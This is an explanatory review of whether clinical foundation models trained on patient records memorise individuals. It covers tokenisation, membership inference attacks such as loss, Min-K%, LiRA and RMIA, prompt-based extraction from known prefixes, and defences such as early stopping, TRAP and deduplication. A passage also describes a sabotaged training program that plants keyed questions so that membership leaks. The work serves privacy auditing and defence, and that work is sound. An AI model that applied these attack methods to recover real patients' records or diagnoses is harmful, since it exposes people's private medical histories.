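# Can patient records be recovered from clinical foundation models? Memorisation, membership inference and defences

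## Patient records as training sequences, and the ways they can leak

A clinical foundation model is a neural network trained on the electronic health records (EHRs) of many patients and reused for many tasks, such as estimating the risk of death in hospital or simulating the course of an illness. An EHR is the digital record of a patient's diagnoses, drugs, tests, procedures and visits. Most of these models process EHRs much as a language model processes text. They take one patient's events in time order, called the patient trajectory, and learn to predict what comes next. Such a model can continue any partial history, so a person who knows the first part of somebody's record might be able to recover the rest by prompting the model with it.

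The evidence so far suggests that models of coded events retain faint traces of individual patients, but that there is no dependable way to extract a record. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, trained such a model on the records of 228,508 patients from one Boston hospital. Given a few hundred tokens of a record, it reproduced the next hundred only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more accurately for patients in the training data than for comparable patients outside it. An otherwise identical model, trained on the same records with a random label attached to each, recovered those labels slightly more often than a coin toss would. A model deliberately overtrained on just 1,000 patients recovered their labels almost perfectly, so these networks can memorise patients. It is harder to establish whether a model in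 normal use has done so, and few researchers have checked.

### From chart to token sequence

A token is the smallest unit a sequence model reads, which is a word or part of a word in a text model and a piece of a medical event in a clinical one. The most widely copied method for making clinical tokens comes from ETHOS, a model built from hospital data in *Zero Shot Health Trajectory Prediction Using Transformer* (Renc, Jia and colleagues, 2024).

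ETHOS splits medical codes into tokens that follow the levels of meaning within each code. In the ICD-10-CM classification of diagnoses, E11 is type 2 diabetes and E11.65 is type 2 diabetes with high blood sugar. ETHOS uses one token for the first three characters of a diagnosis code, a second for the next two, and a third for any that remain. The drug metformin, A10BA02 in the ATC classification, becomes A10, B and A02. Procedure codes take one token per character, up to seven. A laboratory result takes two tokens, one for the test and one for the decile of its value, with the decile boundaries computed from the training data. ETHOS inserts time-gap tokens between events and then discards the exact times. There are 13 of these tokens, the shortest for 5 to 15 minutes and the longest for six months. Gaps under five minutes get no token, and a gap of more than a year becomes a string of six-month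 tokens.

An invented patient shows the result. She is 52 and married, and her record opens in 2012.

| What the hospital recorded | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Fixed facts | female · race · married · body-mass decile · 50–55 years old · 40–45 years after 1970 |
| 09:10, arrives at the emergency department | emergency start |
| 11:40, blood glucose 290 mg/dL | 2–6 hours · glucose · Q10 |
| 18:30, moves to a ward with diagnosis E11.65 | 6–12 hours · emergency end · Q7 (length of stay) · inpatient start · admission type · insurance · E11 · 65 |
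| 22:50, receives metformin | 2–6 hours · A10 · B · A02 |
| 10:15 next day, goes home | 6–12 hours · inpatient end · Q1 (length of stay) · home · billing group |
| 17 months later, returns | 6 months · 6 months · 6 months · emergency start |

That makes 31 tokens. Nobody can recover 290 mg/dL or 11:40 from a model that received only "top decile" and "two to six hours". But the diagnosis, the drug, the order of events and their rough spacing all survive, and these make a history sensitive and recognisable. Small differences in tokenisation also matter. The 2024 scheme puts age into five-year bands. The later version, described in *Foundation model of electronic medical records for adaptive risk estimation* (Renc, Grzeszczyk and colleagues, 2025), has 19 gap tokens and encodes age as two decile tokens, so that 46 becomes Q5 and Q7. This gives an exact age in years, which identifies a patient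 more precisely than a five-year band.

### Training on the next token

Write $w^{i}_{j}$ for the $j$-th token of patient $i$. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log P\left(w^{i}_{j}\mid w^{i}_{1},\dots,w^{i}_{j-1}\right)$$

It is the ordinary language-modelling objective, which Kraljevic, Bean and colleagues (2024) wrote out in *Foresight* for patients instead of documents. Just before the metformin in the invented record, the true next token is A10. If the model gives A10 a probability of 0.2, that token adds 1.61 to the loss (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.9, it adds only 0.11.

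The model can get from 0.2 to 0.9 in two ways. It can learn the general pattern that people with high blood sugar receive glucose-lowering drugs, which is generalisation, or its parameters can store something specific to this woman, which is memorisation. Both lower the loss equally, and which one prevails depends on factors such as repetition, model size and length of training. The loss is also summed over tokens rather than patients. ETHOS joins all trajectories into one long stream and draws training windows from it, so a patient with a long history supplies far more prediction targets than a patient with a short one. In the Boston data, Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining*, found that patients' trajectories cluster around a length of about 100 tokens, while training exposure peaks at trajectories of about 10,000 tokens.

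The same trained network can be used in three ways. First, a user can read its probabilities for the next token as a prediction. At the point of discharge, ETHOS ranked the correct billing group first, out of 771, in 84.8% of hospital stays. Second, software can generate a possible future for the patient by drawing one token from those probabilities, adding it to the history and repeating until it draws a stopping token such as death or discharge. To estimate risk, the 2025 version of ETHOS simulates 100 futures for a patient, and if 12 of them include a death in hospital, the estimated risk is 12%. Third, while computing its probabilities, the network converts the history into a long list of numbers called an embedding, which a hospital can feed into its own small classifier.

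### The models, and the data behind the audits

Foresight, from King's College London, forecasts medical concepts that software has extracted from free-text notes. Kraljevic and colleagues trained it on three hospital collections covering 811,336 patients in total, and deleted every concept that occurred fewer than 100 times, partly because rare concepts could identify people. A later national version led to a dispute within the NHS. Delphi-2M uses coarser records, which contain the age at first diagnosis for each broad disease code, plus sex, body mass, smoking and drinking, but no laboratory values or drugs. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) fitted its 2.2 million parameters to data from 402,799 volunteers in the UK Biobank research cohort. A second term in its loss trains it to predict the time until the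 next event.

CEHR-GPT generates synthetic records. EHRMamba forecasts coded events, as Foresight does. Foresight has a transformer backbone, but *Clin-JEPA*, a 2026 paper on another record model, lists EHRMamba as having a state-space backbone, which carries a running summary of the sequence forward. Encoders return an embedding instead of writing a continuation of the record. They include BEHRT, which covers 301 disorders, and Stanford's CLMBR-T, which was trained on the records of 2.57 million patients.

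Stanford has not released that cohort, and training cohorts like it usually stay private. To test whether a model has memorised patient records, an auditor needs to know which patients were in its training data. Audits therefore often rely on MIMIC-IV, a de-identified collection from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center (BIDMC) in Boston that covers almost 300,000 people who came to its emergency department or wards between 2008 and 2019. Researchers can obtain it by registering, taking a course on human-subjects research and signing a data use agreement. ETHOS was trained on MIMIC-IV, as was the version of EHRMamba that Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) audited in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*. They chose that model partly because researchers can obtain its training data.

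Placidi and colleagues counted 285,606 patients and 363 million tokens in version 2.2 of the data after ETHOS tokenisation. The median trajectory has 338 tokens, and 14.2% of patients have more than the 2,048 tokens that such a model typically processes at once. The longest trajectory in Stibbe and colleagues' training set has 221,352 tokens. The records come from one American teaching hospital and include a lot of intensive care, so findings about them may not carry over to models trained on other kinds of records, such as those from general practice.

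### Why removing names is not enough

MIMIC-IV contains no names, and its curators shifted each patient's dates by a random amount. The date shift adds little protection once the records are converted to tokens, because ETHOS discards the dates anyway and keeps the gaps between events. The resulting sequence of codes can still be unique to one patient.

Loukides, Denny and Malin (2010), in *The disclosure of diagnosis codes can breach research participants' privacy*, studied the risk of linkage, in which someone who holds named clinical records matches them to a released research dataset without names by comparing diagnosis codes. In related work at Vanderbilt University, Loukides, Gkoulalas-Divanis and Malin used diagnosis codes to identify the patients in 96% of 2,762 cases, according to Scientific American's *Researchers aim to prevent identity theft from medical records*. An ETHOS trajectory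 contains not only diagnosis codes but also drugs, test results, procedures, and the order and spacing of all these events.

Distinctive records are not known to have led to widespread re-identification. A study from the hospital behind MIMIC-IV found no reports between 2016 and 2021 of patients being re-identified through publicly available health data, and BIDMC's *Risks of Sharing De-Identified Health Care Data for Research Purposes Are Low* (2022) rates the risk as extremely low compared with that of an ordinary data breach. These findings deserve weight, but a count of reports misses any re-identification that nobody noticed or published. The count also concerns shared datasets, and an attacker would have to work differently against a model.

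An attacker targeting a model can start from a known person, instead of having to work out whose anonymous record they are looking at, as they would with a dataset. An employer, relative or insurer who knows a few dated facts about someone can write them as tokens and prompt the model with them as a prefix, the opening part of a trajectory. If no other training patient shares that prefix, any patient-specific memory it triggers can only be of that person. Stibbe and colleagues based one of their tests on this idea. For each of 600 patients with a depression diagnosis, they found the shortest prefix that distinguished the patient's trajectory from all others in the training set. These prefixes were short enough to contain little clinically useful information. A prefix that is unique among 228,508 patients may not be unique in Massachusetts, but an attacker who already knows the patient's name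 doesn't need the prefix to identify them.

### Three leaks and four levels of access

The least that can leak from a model is the fact that a patient was in its training data. Finding this out is called membership inference. It is nearly harmless when the data come from a general hospital, but one of the three collections used for Foresight consisted of patients with a serious mental illness at a London psychiatric trust. Anyone who learned that a neighbour was in that collection would also learn that the neighbour had a serious mental illness.

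In attribute disclosure, an attacker who knows part of a patient's history learns a further fact from the model. This is hard to distinguish from legitimate use because clinicians want models to infer unknown facts. Tonekaboni and colleagues use an example to distinguish the two. A model should flag possible tuberculosis in a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but not in a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that patient had tuberculosis in the training data.

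Extraction reveals the most, because the model reproduces part of a training record. Tonekaboni and colleagues define generative memorisation as a model continuing a prefix, always choosing the most likely next token, so that the prefix and continuation together form part of a real record. Taken literally, a routine run of normal blood tests would meet this definition for thousands of people, so a match is evidence of memorisation only if matches occur more often for training patients than for comparable patients whose records were held out of training.

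An attacker's success also depends on how much access the model's owner provides. Many owners let users submit prompts and see only generated samples. An attacker can roughly estimate a token's probability by counting how often it appears, but with 100 samples the standard error can reach five percentage points, and a rare token may never appear. Direct access to token probabilities removes this sampling noise. The attacker can then feed in a complete candidate record and compute the model's loss on it, which training reduced for the patients in the training data.

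Attackers can also use embeddings, which are the main route with encoders. They train a small second model, called a probe, to predict from an embedding a patient's diagnosis or whether a record was in the training data. Anyone who holds the weights can use all of these routes, inspect the network's internal workings, and query the model without limit or logging on a private machine. Renc and colleagues have already published the ETHOS weights openly on the web, so anyone can download a model trained on MIMIC-IV without signing the agreement that governs MIMIC-IV.

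### How to read the error rates

Most membership attacks give each patient a score and flag those above a cut-off as having been in the training data. The true-positive rate is the share of training patients the attack flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of held-out patients it wrongly flags. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all possible cut-offs as the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the random-label test by Stibbe and colleagues, the positive cases are patients with label A and the negative ones are patients with label B. The full-scale model reached 0.549 on its training patients at its best checkpoint, which means it scored a random A patient higher for label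 A than a random B patient about 55% of the time. The AUROC was 0.500 on held-out patients and 1.000 for the model overtrained on 1,000 patients.

An attack with an AUROC close to 0.5 can still seriously expose some patients, because AUROC averages over everyone. Suppose an attack recognises 1% of training patients with certainty and guesses about the rest. Its AUROC is 0.505, barely above chance, yet in a training set of 228,508 it exposes about 2,285 people. The true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate is therefore a better measure of exposure for the worst-off patients than AUROC.

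Low false-positive rates matter to the attacker as well. Suppose a town has 100,000 people, and 1,000 of them are training patients. An attack that identifies half of the training patients with a false-positive rate of 5% flags 500 people correctly and 4,950 wrongly, so a person it flags was probably not in the training data. A stricter cut-off that identifies only a tenth of the training patients, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, flags 100 people correctly and 99 wrongly.

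## What makes a model retain individual patients

To separate memorisation from generalisation, a researcher can train some models with a patient's record and some without it, then compare how well each group predicts it. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined memorisation this way for the labels in a classification task. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, extended the definition to language models:

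$$\mathrm{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S\not\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a record, $S$ is a random subset of the data, $A(S)$ is the model trained on $S$, and $M$ measures how well that model predicts the record. For the invented patient who received metformin, suppose models trained with her record give the metformin token an average probability of 0.9, and models trained without her record give it 0.7. Generalisation then accounts for the 0.7 and memorisation for the other 0.2.

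Zhang and colleagues estimated this quantity for three collections of text. For each collection, they trained 400 models on random quarters of the documents, so about 100 models had trained on any given document and 300 had not. Template texts with many near-copies scored low, because removing one copy left the others in place. The hardest texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them failed to learn them. One patient's admissions often resemble each other, as template texts do, so a test has to remove all of a patient's records, because removing a single admission will understate what the model retains.

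Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, did so with real patients. They trained 200 models per dataset, each on a random half of the patients. On tables of emergency records from the Boston hospital, a patient's inclusion significantly changed the predictions for 93.53% of training records with a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees), 3.61% with a neural network and 0.77% with logistic regression. These were classifiers, not sequence models, and a statistically significant change can be very small. Still, the share of records affected varied widely between types of model trained on the same patients.

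Repeating this with a model of patient trajectories would take a lot of computing time. Stibbe and colleagues spent four days training one model, so training 200 would take 800 machine-days. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a version for text models that needs two models instead of hundreds. They split the data in half, train one model on each half, and subtract one model's log-probability for each token from the other's. With only one model per half, though, a difference on any single record may come from chance or from the other people in its half.

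### Why a small average gap is not enough

Overfitting is the best-understood cause of memorisation. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) connected it to membership inference through a deliberately simple attack. The attack assumes that the model's loss on any record lies between 0 and some maximum $B$. The attacker finds the loss on a record and, with probability loss/$B$, guesses that the record was not in the training data. Otherwise, the attacker guesses that it was.

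If the average loss is $L_{\text{train}}$ on training records and $L_{\text{out}}$ on fresh records from the same population, the attacker flags these two groups at rates of $1-L_{\text{train}}/B$ and $1-L_{\text{out}}/B$. Yeom and colleagues call the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates the membership advantage. Subtracting gives

$$\text{advantage}=\frac{L_{\text{out}}-L_{\text{train}}}{B}$$

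The numerator is the generalisation gap, the standard measure of overfitting. The log loss that developers use to train sequence models has no maximum, so this calculation uses the share of tokens a model gets wrong, which cannot exceed 1. The Boston model's reconstructions were 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more accurate for training patients, so this attacker would flag training patients only 0.6 to 0.7 points more often than other patients. This method is crude, and an attacker who allows for how predictable each record is can do better.

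The average also doesn't show how memorisation is distributed across patients. Feldman showed that the expected memorisation score, averaged over the training set, equals the expected generalisation gap. A gap of 0.65 points across 228,508 patients could mean that the model did 0.65 points better on every patient. It could also mean that the model perfectly reproduced the test passage for about 1,485 patients whom it would otherwise have got entirely wrong, and retained nothing about anyone else. In the second case, describing the model as "not overfit" would be misleading for those patients.

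Yeom and colleagues also proved that a model can leak membership almost perfectly with hardly any overfitting. A malicious training program uses secret keys to turn each training record into a meaningless question with a fixed answer, and trains the model on these as well as the original data. An attacker who has the keys can then test whether a record was used in training by asking the question derived from it and checking the model's answer. Ordinary users never ask such questions, so measured overfitting barely changes. The method worked on image classifiers with very little loss of accuracy. It requires sabotage, so it is unlikely to be a hospital's main worry, since rare diseases can concentrate memorisation in a few patients without anyone intending it.

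### Rare diseases and the long tail

Feldman's theory concerns data made up of many subgroups, a few of them common and a great many rare. It assumes that the learning algorithm has no advance information about how common a particular subgroup is, and that it often cannot infer the right label for a rare subgroup from the rest of the data. It also assumes that fitting one example improves predictions for other members of the same subgroup. Under these conditions, a model that does not fit the examples that appear only once must lose accuracy:

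$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\text{best possible error}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb{E}[\text{number of one-off examples not fitted}]$$

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly drawn subgroup, $n$ is the number of training examples, and $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subgroup that appears exactly once among them. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 possible subgroups, in which the $i$-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. In this case $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, and about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subgroup. A model that fits none of these examples has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible error, which is about 15% when there are ten equally common labels.

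Suppose one of the 228,508 Boston patients has an inherited disorder treated with an unusual drug. If the disorder affects one person in 200,000, the hospital may well treat another such patient, and a model that retained the first will better predict the drug for the second. If the diagnosis was a typing error, retaining it won't improve predictions for anyone else. A rare disorder and an error look the same when each appears only once, so the most accurate policy is to fit both. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, likewise says that models probably memorise all the rare examples in the tail of the data, but that only some of these improve predictions for other cases.

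Experiments in image classification support the theory. In follow-up work, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found that removing the memorised examples from the training set made models significantly less accurate. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorisation may also help by letting a model combine rare features it memorised separately. The clinical equivalent would be a patient with two rare disorders that the model had memorised from different patients.

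But the theory justifies retaining much less than a whole record. To help the next patient with the inherited disorder, the model needs the link from diagnosis to drug, but not the first patient's broken wrist or the gap between her visits. Clinical tokenisation also weakens the assumption that nothing else in the data helps with a rare case, because ETHOS gives a rare diagnosis the same first token as more common related diagnoses. Other theorists have used information theory to argue that a learner must memorise one-off data points, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), another survey, describes it as unclear whether this holds for more typical datasets. If only one training patient has the disorder, even the link from diagnosis to drug is a fact about a single person. Foresight's developers avoided this problem by deleting rare concepts,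 so the model cannot forecast them.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested which facts text models memorise during training. They invented job applications in which an unstated rule determined each applicant's portal number from other details. When the rule was easy, the models learned it and had memorised almost nothing at the point of lowest validation loss. When the rule was too hard to learn, the models could reduce their loss only by memorising which number belonged to which name. By analogy, a clinical model should memorise an event that the patient's earlier record does not predict, such as a road accident, more readily than a predictable one, such as the tenth prescription for the same drug.

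### How much a model has room to store

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured storage capacity by training small GPT-style models on random tokens. Random data contain no patterns to learn, so any improvement in predicting them must be memorisation. A set of $N$ sequences, each of $S$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$, contains exactly $NS\log_2 V$ bits of information. From this total, the researchers subtracted the bits needed to encode the same data with the trained model's help, and they enlarged the dataset until the difference stopped growing. It levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, with a mean of 3.51 in 16-bit arithmetic and 3.83 in 32-bit.

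The Boston model has 49.5 million parameters, which gives it a capacity of about 178 million bits.

| | 228,508 patients | 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity per patient | about 780 bits | about 178,000 bits |
| Capacity per token, at the mean of 1,269 tokens | 0.61 bits | 140 bits |

If all 4,509 tokens in the vocabulary were equally likely, an average record would take about 15,400 bits to write out. General medical patterns make most of that predictable. Placidi and colleagues trained models of the same size on the same hospital's data and reached a validation loss of about 0.86 per token, or 1.24 bits if they used natural logarithms, as is usual. At that rate, the average record needs about 1,570 bits beyond the general patterns. This is twice the full-scale model's capacity per record, so the model cannot hold every record in full. With only 1,000 patients, it would have room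 for more than eleven times the full 15,400 bits per record. The deliberately overtrained model had this much spare capacity, as does a shared model that a hospital adapts to the patients of one small clinic. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found more memorisation in text models when the fine-tuning dataset was smaller.

The figure of 780 bits is an average, so it does not limit what a model can retain about any one patient. A model could store thousands of records in full and retain nothing about the rest. A damaging fact also takes very little space, since whether somebody has HIV is at most one bit. However, the same parameters must also hold general patterns, which leaves an average of less than 780 bits for each patient. Morris and colleagues measured models of up to 20 million parameters, trained for a million steps on random strings, and clinical training may use a model's capacity quite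 differently.

Limited capacity cannot explain why the Boston model memorised so little. One random label per patient comes to 228,508 bits, roughly 0.13% of the model's estimated capacity, yet the model recovered the labels only slightly better than chance. The comparison with text models is closer for membership inference. The simplest attack that Morris and colleagues tried was close to guessing, on average, at about seven training tokens per parameter, and the Boston model had about six. How developers train a model seems to matter at least as much as its capacity.

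### Passes over the data

Stibbe and colleagues directly tested only one such choice on coded events, the length of training. Each training step covered 128 windows of 2,048 tokens, and the training set has 290 million tokens, so the number of steps determines the number of passes over the data.

| Checkpoint | Approximate passes | AUROC for the random labels of training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 27 | 0.512 |
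| Lowest validation loss | 500 | 0.549 |
| Final | 660 | 0.548 |

Memorisation rose with training and then levelled off. By the end of training, the learning rate had dropped to a tenth of its peak, so the plateau may reflect small updates rather than a natural limit. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that higher learning rates increase memorisation in text models, and Stibbe and colleagues want to see longer runs with other learning-rate schedules. Pass counts do not transfer well from text models. Zhang and colleagues' language models began to overfit after about five passes through the data, whereas the Boston model performed best after 500.

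The usual remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. In Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' text experiments, memorisation kept rising until the model had made about ten times as many passes over the data as that checkpoint needed, so stopping at the checkpoint prevented much of it. Early stopping helped least with rare, unpredictable details in otherwise predictable text. Validation loss is an average, so it can keep falling as the model learns common patterns, even while the model is already memorising a patient's unusual diagnosis.

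Ordinary early stopping would not have reduced label recovery in the Boston model, because recovery was already at its highest at the checkpoint with the lowest loss. A developer would have had to stop far sooner. Recovery was close to chance at the early checkpoint, but only half of the total improvement in validation loss had occurred by then. It is unclear how much clinical accuracy stopping there would lose, because validation loss is an imperfect guide to accuracy. When Placidi and colleagues compared ways of sampling patients, one version had a slightly worse loss than another (0.861 against 0.858) but a better average AUROC on clinical tasks (0.861 against 0.834).

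Ustaomeroglu and colleagues designed their TRAP penalty for the memorisation that early stopping leaves behind. They first train a reference model on one half of the data. While the main model trains on the other half, its loss includes an extra term

$$w\cdot\max\left(0,\;\log p_{\text{main}}-\log p_{\text{ref}}-\epsilon\right)$$

for every token, where $w$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. A token costs extra only when the main model gives it much more probability than a model trained on other people's records does. On student essays and on clinical case reports with invented patient identifiers, this brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model at little cost in performance. For rare diseases it runs straight into Feldman's argument. If the only patient with a disorder is in the main model's half, the reference model has never encountered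 the link between the disorder and its drug, and the penalty will suppress it along with everything else that is peculiar to that patient.

### Copies, near-copies and repeated codes

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that language models reproduce more of their training data when a passage is duplicated more often, when the model is larger and when the prompt is longer. All three relationships are log-linear, so each tenfold increase adds roughly the same amount of reproduced text. Developers can address exact copies through deduplication, which means deleting the extras before training. In patient data, they would look for people whom a hospital registered twice, or who appear in the records of two hospitals that pooled their data.

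Near-copies are harder to deal with than exact copies. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, planted invented passages of 100 tokens in the training data of four text models, together with altered versions of each passage. They then worked out how many exact copies would have had the same effect on a membership attack. The effect of an altered version depended far more on the tokens it shared with the original than on shared meaning. A version with 10 tokens replaced counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and one with 50 replaced counted for 0.13 to 0.19. In one of the models, inserting a token between blocks of 20 left the value at 0.83, while reversing the relative order of a tenth of all token pairs reduced it to about 0.53.

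The record of a chronic illness can contain many near-copies, since a patient on dialysis generates almost the same sequence of codes at every session. If the figures for text held for coded events, ten sessions that each differed from the original in a tenth of their tokens would together add about as much to memorisation as six or seven exact copies. Standard text deduplication removes exact matches of at least 50 tokens, so it would miss many of these near-copies. For passages with about 1,000 exact copies in a large web collection, Shilov and colleagues estimated that such a filter would still leave some 2,500 near-copies per passage at a distance of 20 edits. A stricter filter would delete the dialysis sessions, which the model needs to predict the next one. Copied-forward text in clinical notes poses a similar problem. Neither Carlini and colleagues nor Shilov and colleagues worked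 with coded events, so for patient trajectories both the risk from near-copies and the benefit of deduplication are extrapolations.

When a code recurs throughout one record, such as diabetes at every visit, each recurrence is another training target. But once the code is in the context, the model can copy it forward without storing anything about the patient, so the effect of repetition is less obvious. When Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested whether models had memorised names and phone numbers in essays, they prevented such copying by starting the context just after the last earlier mention. If a record is longer than the model's context window, the earlier mention may fall outside it, and the model can then predict the code only from general patterns or memory. A developer could keep only the first occurrence of each diagnosis, as the data behind Delphi-2M do, but would lose information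 about relapses. Stibbe and colleagues did not vary repetition within a record, and the text studies offer no direct equivalent.

### Long records and how patients share a window

The longest record in the Boston training set has 657 times as many tokens as the median one. Long records are riskier because they contain more distinctive facts and near-copies, not because the model trains on each event more often. ETHOS samples from a single stream in which each token comes up about equally often, whichever patient it belongs to. Capping the tokens per patient directly limits how much of this material a record contributes, but it discards history from the sickest people.

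Placidi and colleagues tried a gentler approach, which gives each patient a chosen share of the training targets:

$$\text{share}_i=\frac{M_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j M_j^{\alpha}}$$

$M_i$ is the number of targets in patient $i$'s record, and $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1, unrelated to Feldman's frequencies. The longest record gets about 657 times the median patient's share at $\alpha=1$, about 180 times at $\alpha=0.8$, and the same share at $\alpha=0$. Their best method used $\alpha=0.8$ and raised F1, which combines precision and recall, by 9.3% relative to the ordinary stream. Evidently, long records can be given somewhat less weight without harming accuracy.

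Placidi and colleagues did not measure memorisation, and giving each patient an equal share of training could increase it for patients with short records. In a run of 500,000 steps, equal shares would give each patient about 574,000 training targets. Each of the median patient's 337 tokens would appear about 1,700 times, compared with about 450 in the ordinary stream, while the tokens of the longest record would appear two or three times. A hard cap would also increase the repetition of short records, though by less, unless the developer shortens training to match the smaller dataset.

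Joining records into a stream also puts unrelated patients in the same window. Unless the developer prevents it, the model uses the end of one patient's history as context for the start of the next patient's. Placidi and colleagues found that tokens just after a boundary directed substantial attention to the previous patient. The order of the stream is fixed, so the same two patients are adjacent in every pass. A model could in principle learn to associate one patient's last admission with the other's first, so a prompt built from one record might elicit part of the other. A mask that blocks attention across patient boundaries prevents this. Placidi and colleagues found that the mask slightly improved the average of all four accuracy measures (F1 rose from 0.420 to 0.430), so developers have little reason to omit it, even before anyone establishes whether such associations form.

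## Inferring whether a patient was in the training data

Researchers define membership inference as a game between a challenger, who trains a model, and an attacker. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, give a standard version. Applied to patients, it has four steps:

1. The challenger draws a random set of patients from a population and trains a model on their records.
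2. The challenger tosses a coin to decide whether to pick one of these training patients or someone else from the same population.
3. The attacker receives the chosen patient's record, can query the model, and can collect other records from the population.
4. The attacker guesses whether the patient was in the training data.

The attacker already has the patient's record and wants to learn only whether it was in the training data. Patients in the training data and patients outside it come from the same population, so the record alone doesn't reveal the answer. If the attacker consistently guesses better than chance, the information must come from the model.

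### From raw loss to likelihood ratios

The simplest attack flags a patient if the model's average loss on the record is low enough. For a trajectory of $T$ tokens, the score is

$$s_{\text{loss}}(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

and the attacker accuses everyone above a cut-off. This takes nothing more than the model's probability for each token in the record.

Carlini and colleagues tried this on an image classifier with 92% test accuracy. The attack was right about 60% of the time overall. It was right only 48% of the time for the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which should have been the easiest to identify as training data. For the 1% with the highest loss, it was always right that the images were not in the training data. A model probably never trained on an example it does badly on, but it may do well on an example simply because the example is easy.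 A healthy adult's record of normal annual blood tests, for instance, would have a low loss under almost any clinical model, so the attack would label the adult a training patient whether or not the model had trained on the record.

Min-K% tries to get around this by ignoring the easy tokens. It averages only the $K$% of tokens that the model found least likely:

$$s_{\text{Min-K}}(x)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{t\in E}\log P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

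where $E$ is the set of those tokens. The idea is that an unfamiliar record usually contains a few bad surprises, which training would have softened. A variant, Min-K%++, first standardises each token's log-probability against the model's whole distribution at that position, so the attacker needs the probabilities of the tokens that did not occur as well. Neither version shows how surprising the record would be to a model that had never trained on it.

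The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, estimates this directly. The attacker trains many reference models, half of them with the record and half without, and fits a bell curve to the scores in each group. The test is which curve better explains the target model's score $s$:

$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(s;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

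Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of a bell curve with the given mean and variance. If the two curves are right, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no other test on the same score identifies more training patients at a given false-positive rate.

Two invented patients show the effect of this calibration. Suppose that losses vary between reference models with a standard deviation of 0.03.

| | Routine history | Unusual history |
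|---|---|---|
| Loss on the target model | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| Average loss on reference models without the record | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| Average loss on reference models with the record | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.95 | about 260 |

An attack based on raw loss would classify the patient with the routine history as part of the training data. LiRA gives no evidence that this patient was in the training data, but strong evidence that the other patient was.

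The price is computing time, since the original experiments used up to 256 reference models. A cheaper "offline" version trains only models without the record and measures how far the target's score departs from theirs. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, reduced the number to one or two with an attack called RMIA, which also compares the record with other people's records:

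$$s_{\text{RMIA}}(x)=\Pr_{z}\left(\frac{P_{\text{target}}(x)/\bar{P}(x)}{P_{\text{target}}(z)/\bar{P}(z)}\ge\gamma\right)$$

$\bar{P}$ is the average probability under the reference models, $z$ is a random record from the population, and $\gamma$ is a margin of at least 1. The score is therefore the share of other records that $x$ beats by that margin. If the target model is simply better overall than the reference models, it assigns higher probabilities to all records, and dividing by the figure for $z$ removes that shared increase.

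With one reference model on a standard image dataset, RMIA's AUROC was at least 25% higher than LiRA's. Zarifzadeh and colleagues report that RMIA still outperforms LiRA with a large computing budget, but *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that no attack outperforms LiRA once the attacker has more than 128 reference models.

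### Combining scores over a long trajectory

An image classifier gives one probability per image, but a sequence model gives one per token, so the attacker has to combine them. Averaging can hide the evidence that a record was in the training data. If training reduced the loss by 2 on each of ten unusual tokens in a 1,000-token record and left the rest unchanged, the average loss would fall by only 0.02, less than the standard deviation in the example above.

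Keeping only a few tokens has the opposite drawback. *Tokens for Learning, Tokens for Unlearning* (2025) measured each token's loss against a reference model and found that the membership signal in text accumulates over many tokens, some of which contribute much more than others. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) found that the best way to combine the token signals depends on the model and the data, and an attacker needs extra records to determine it.

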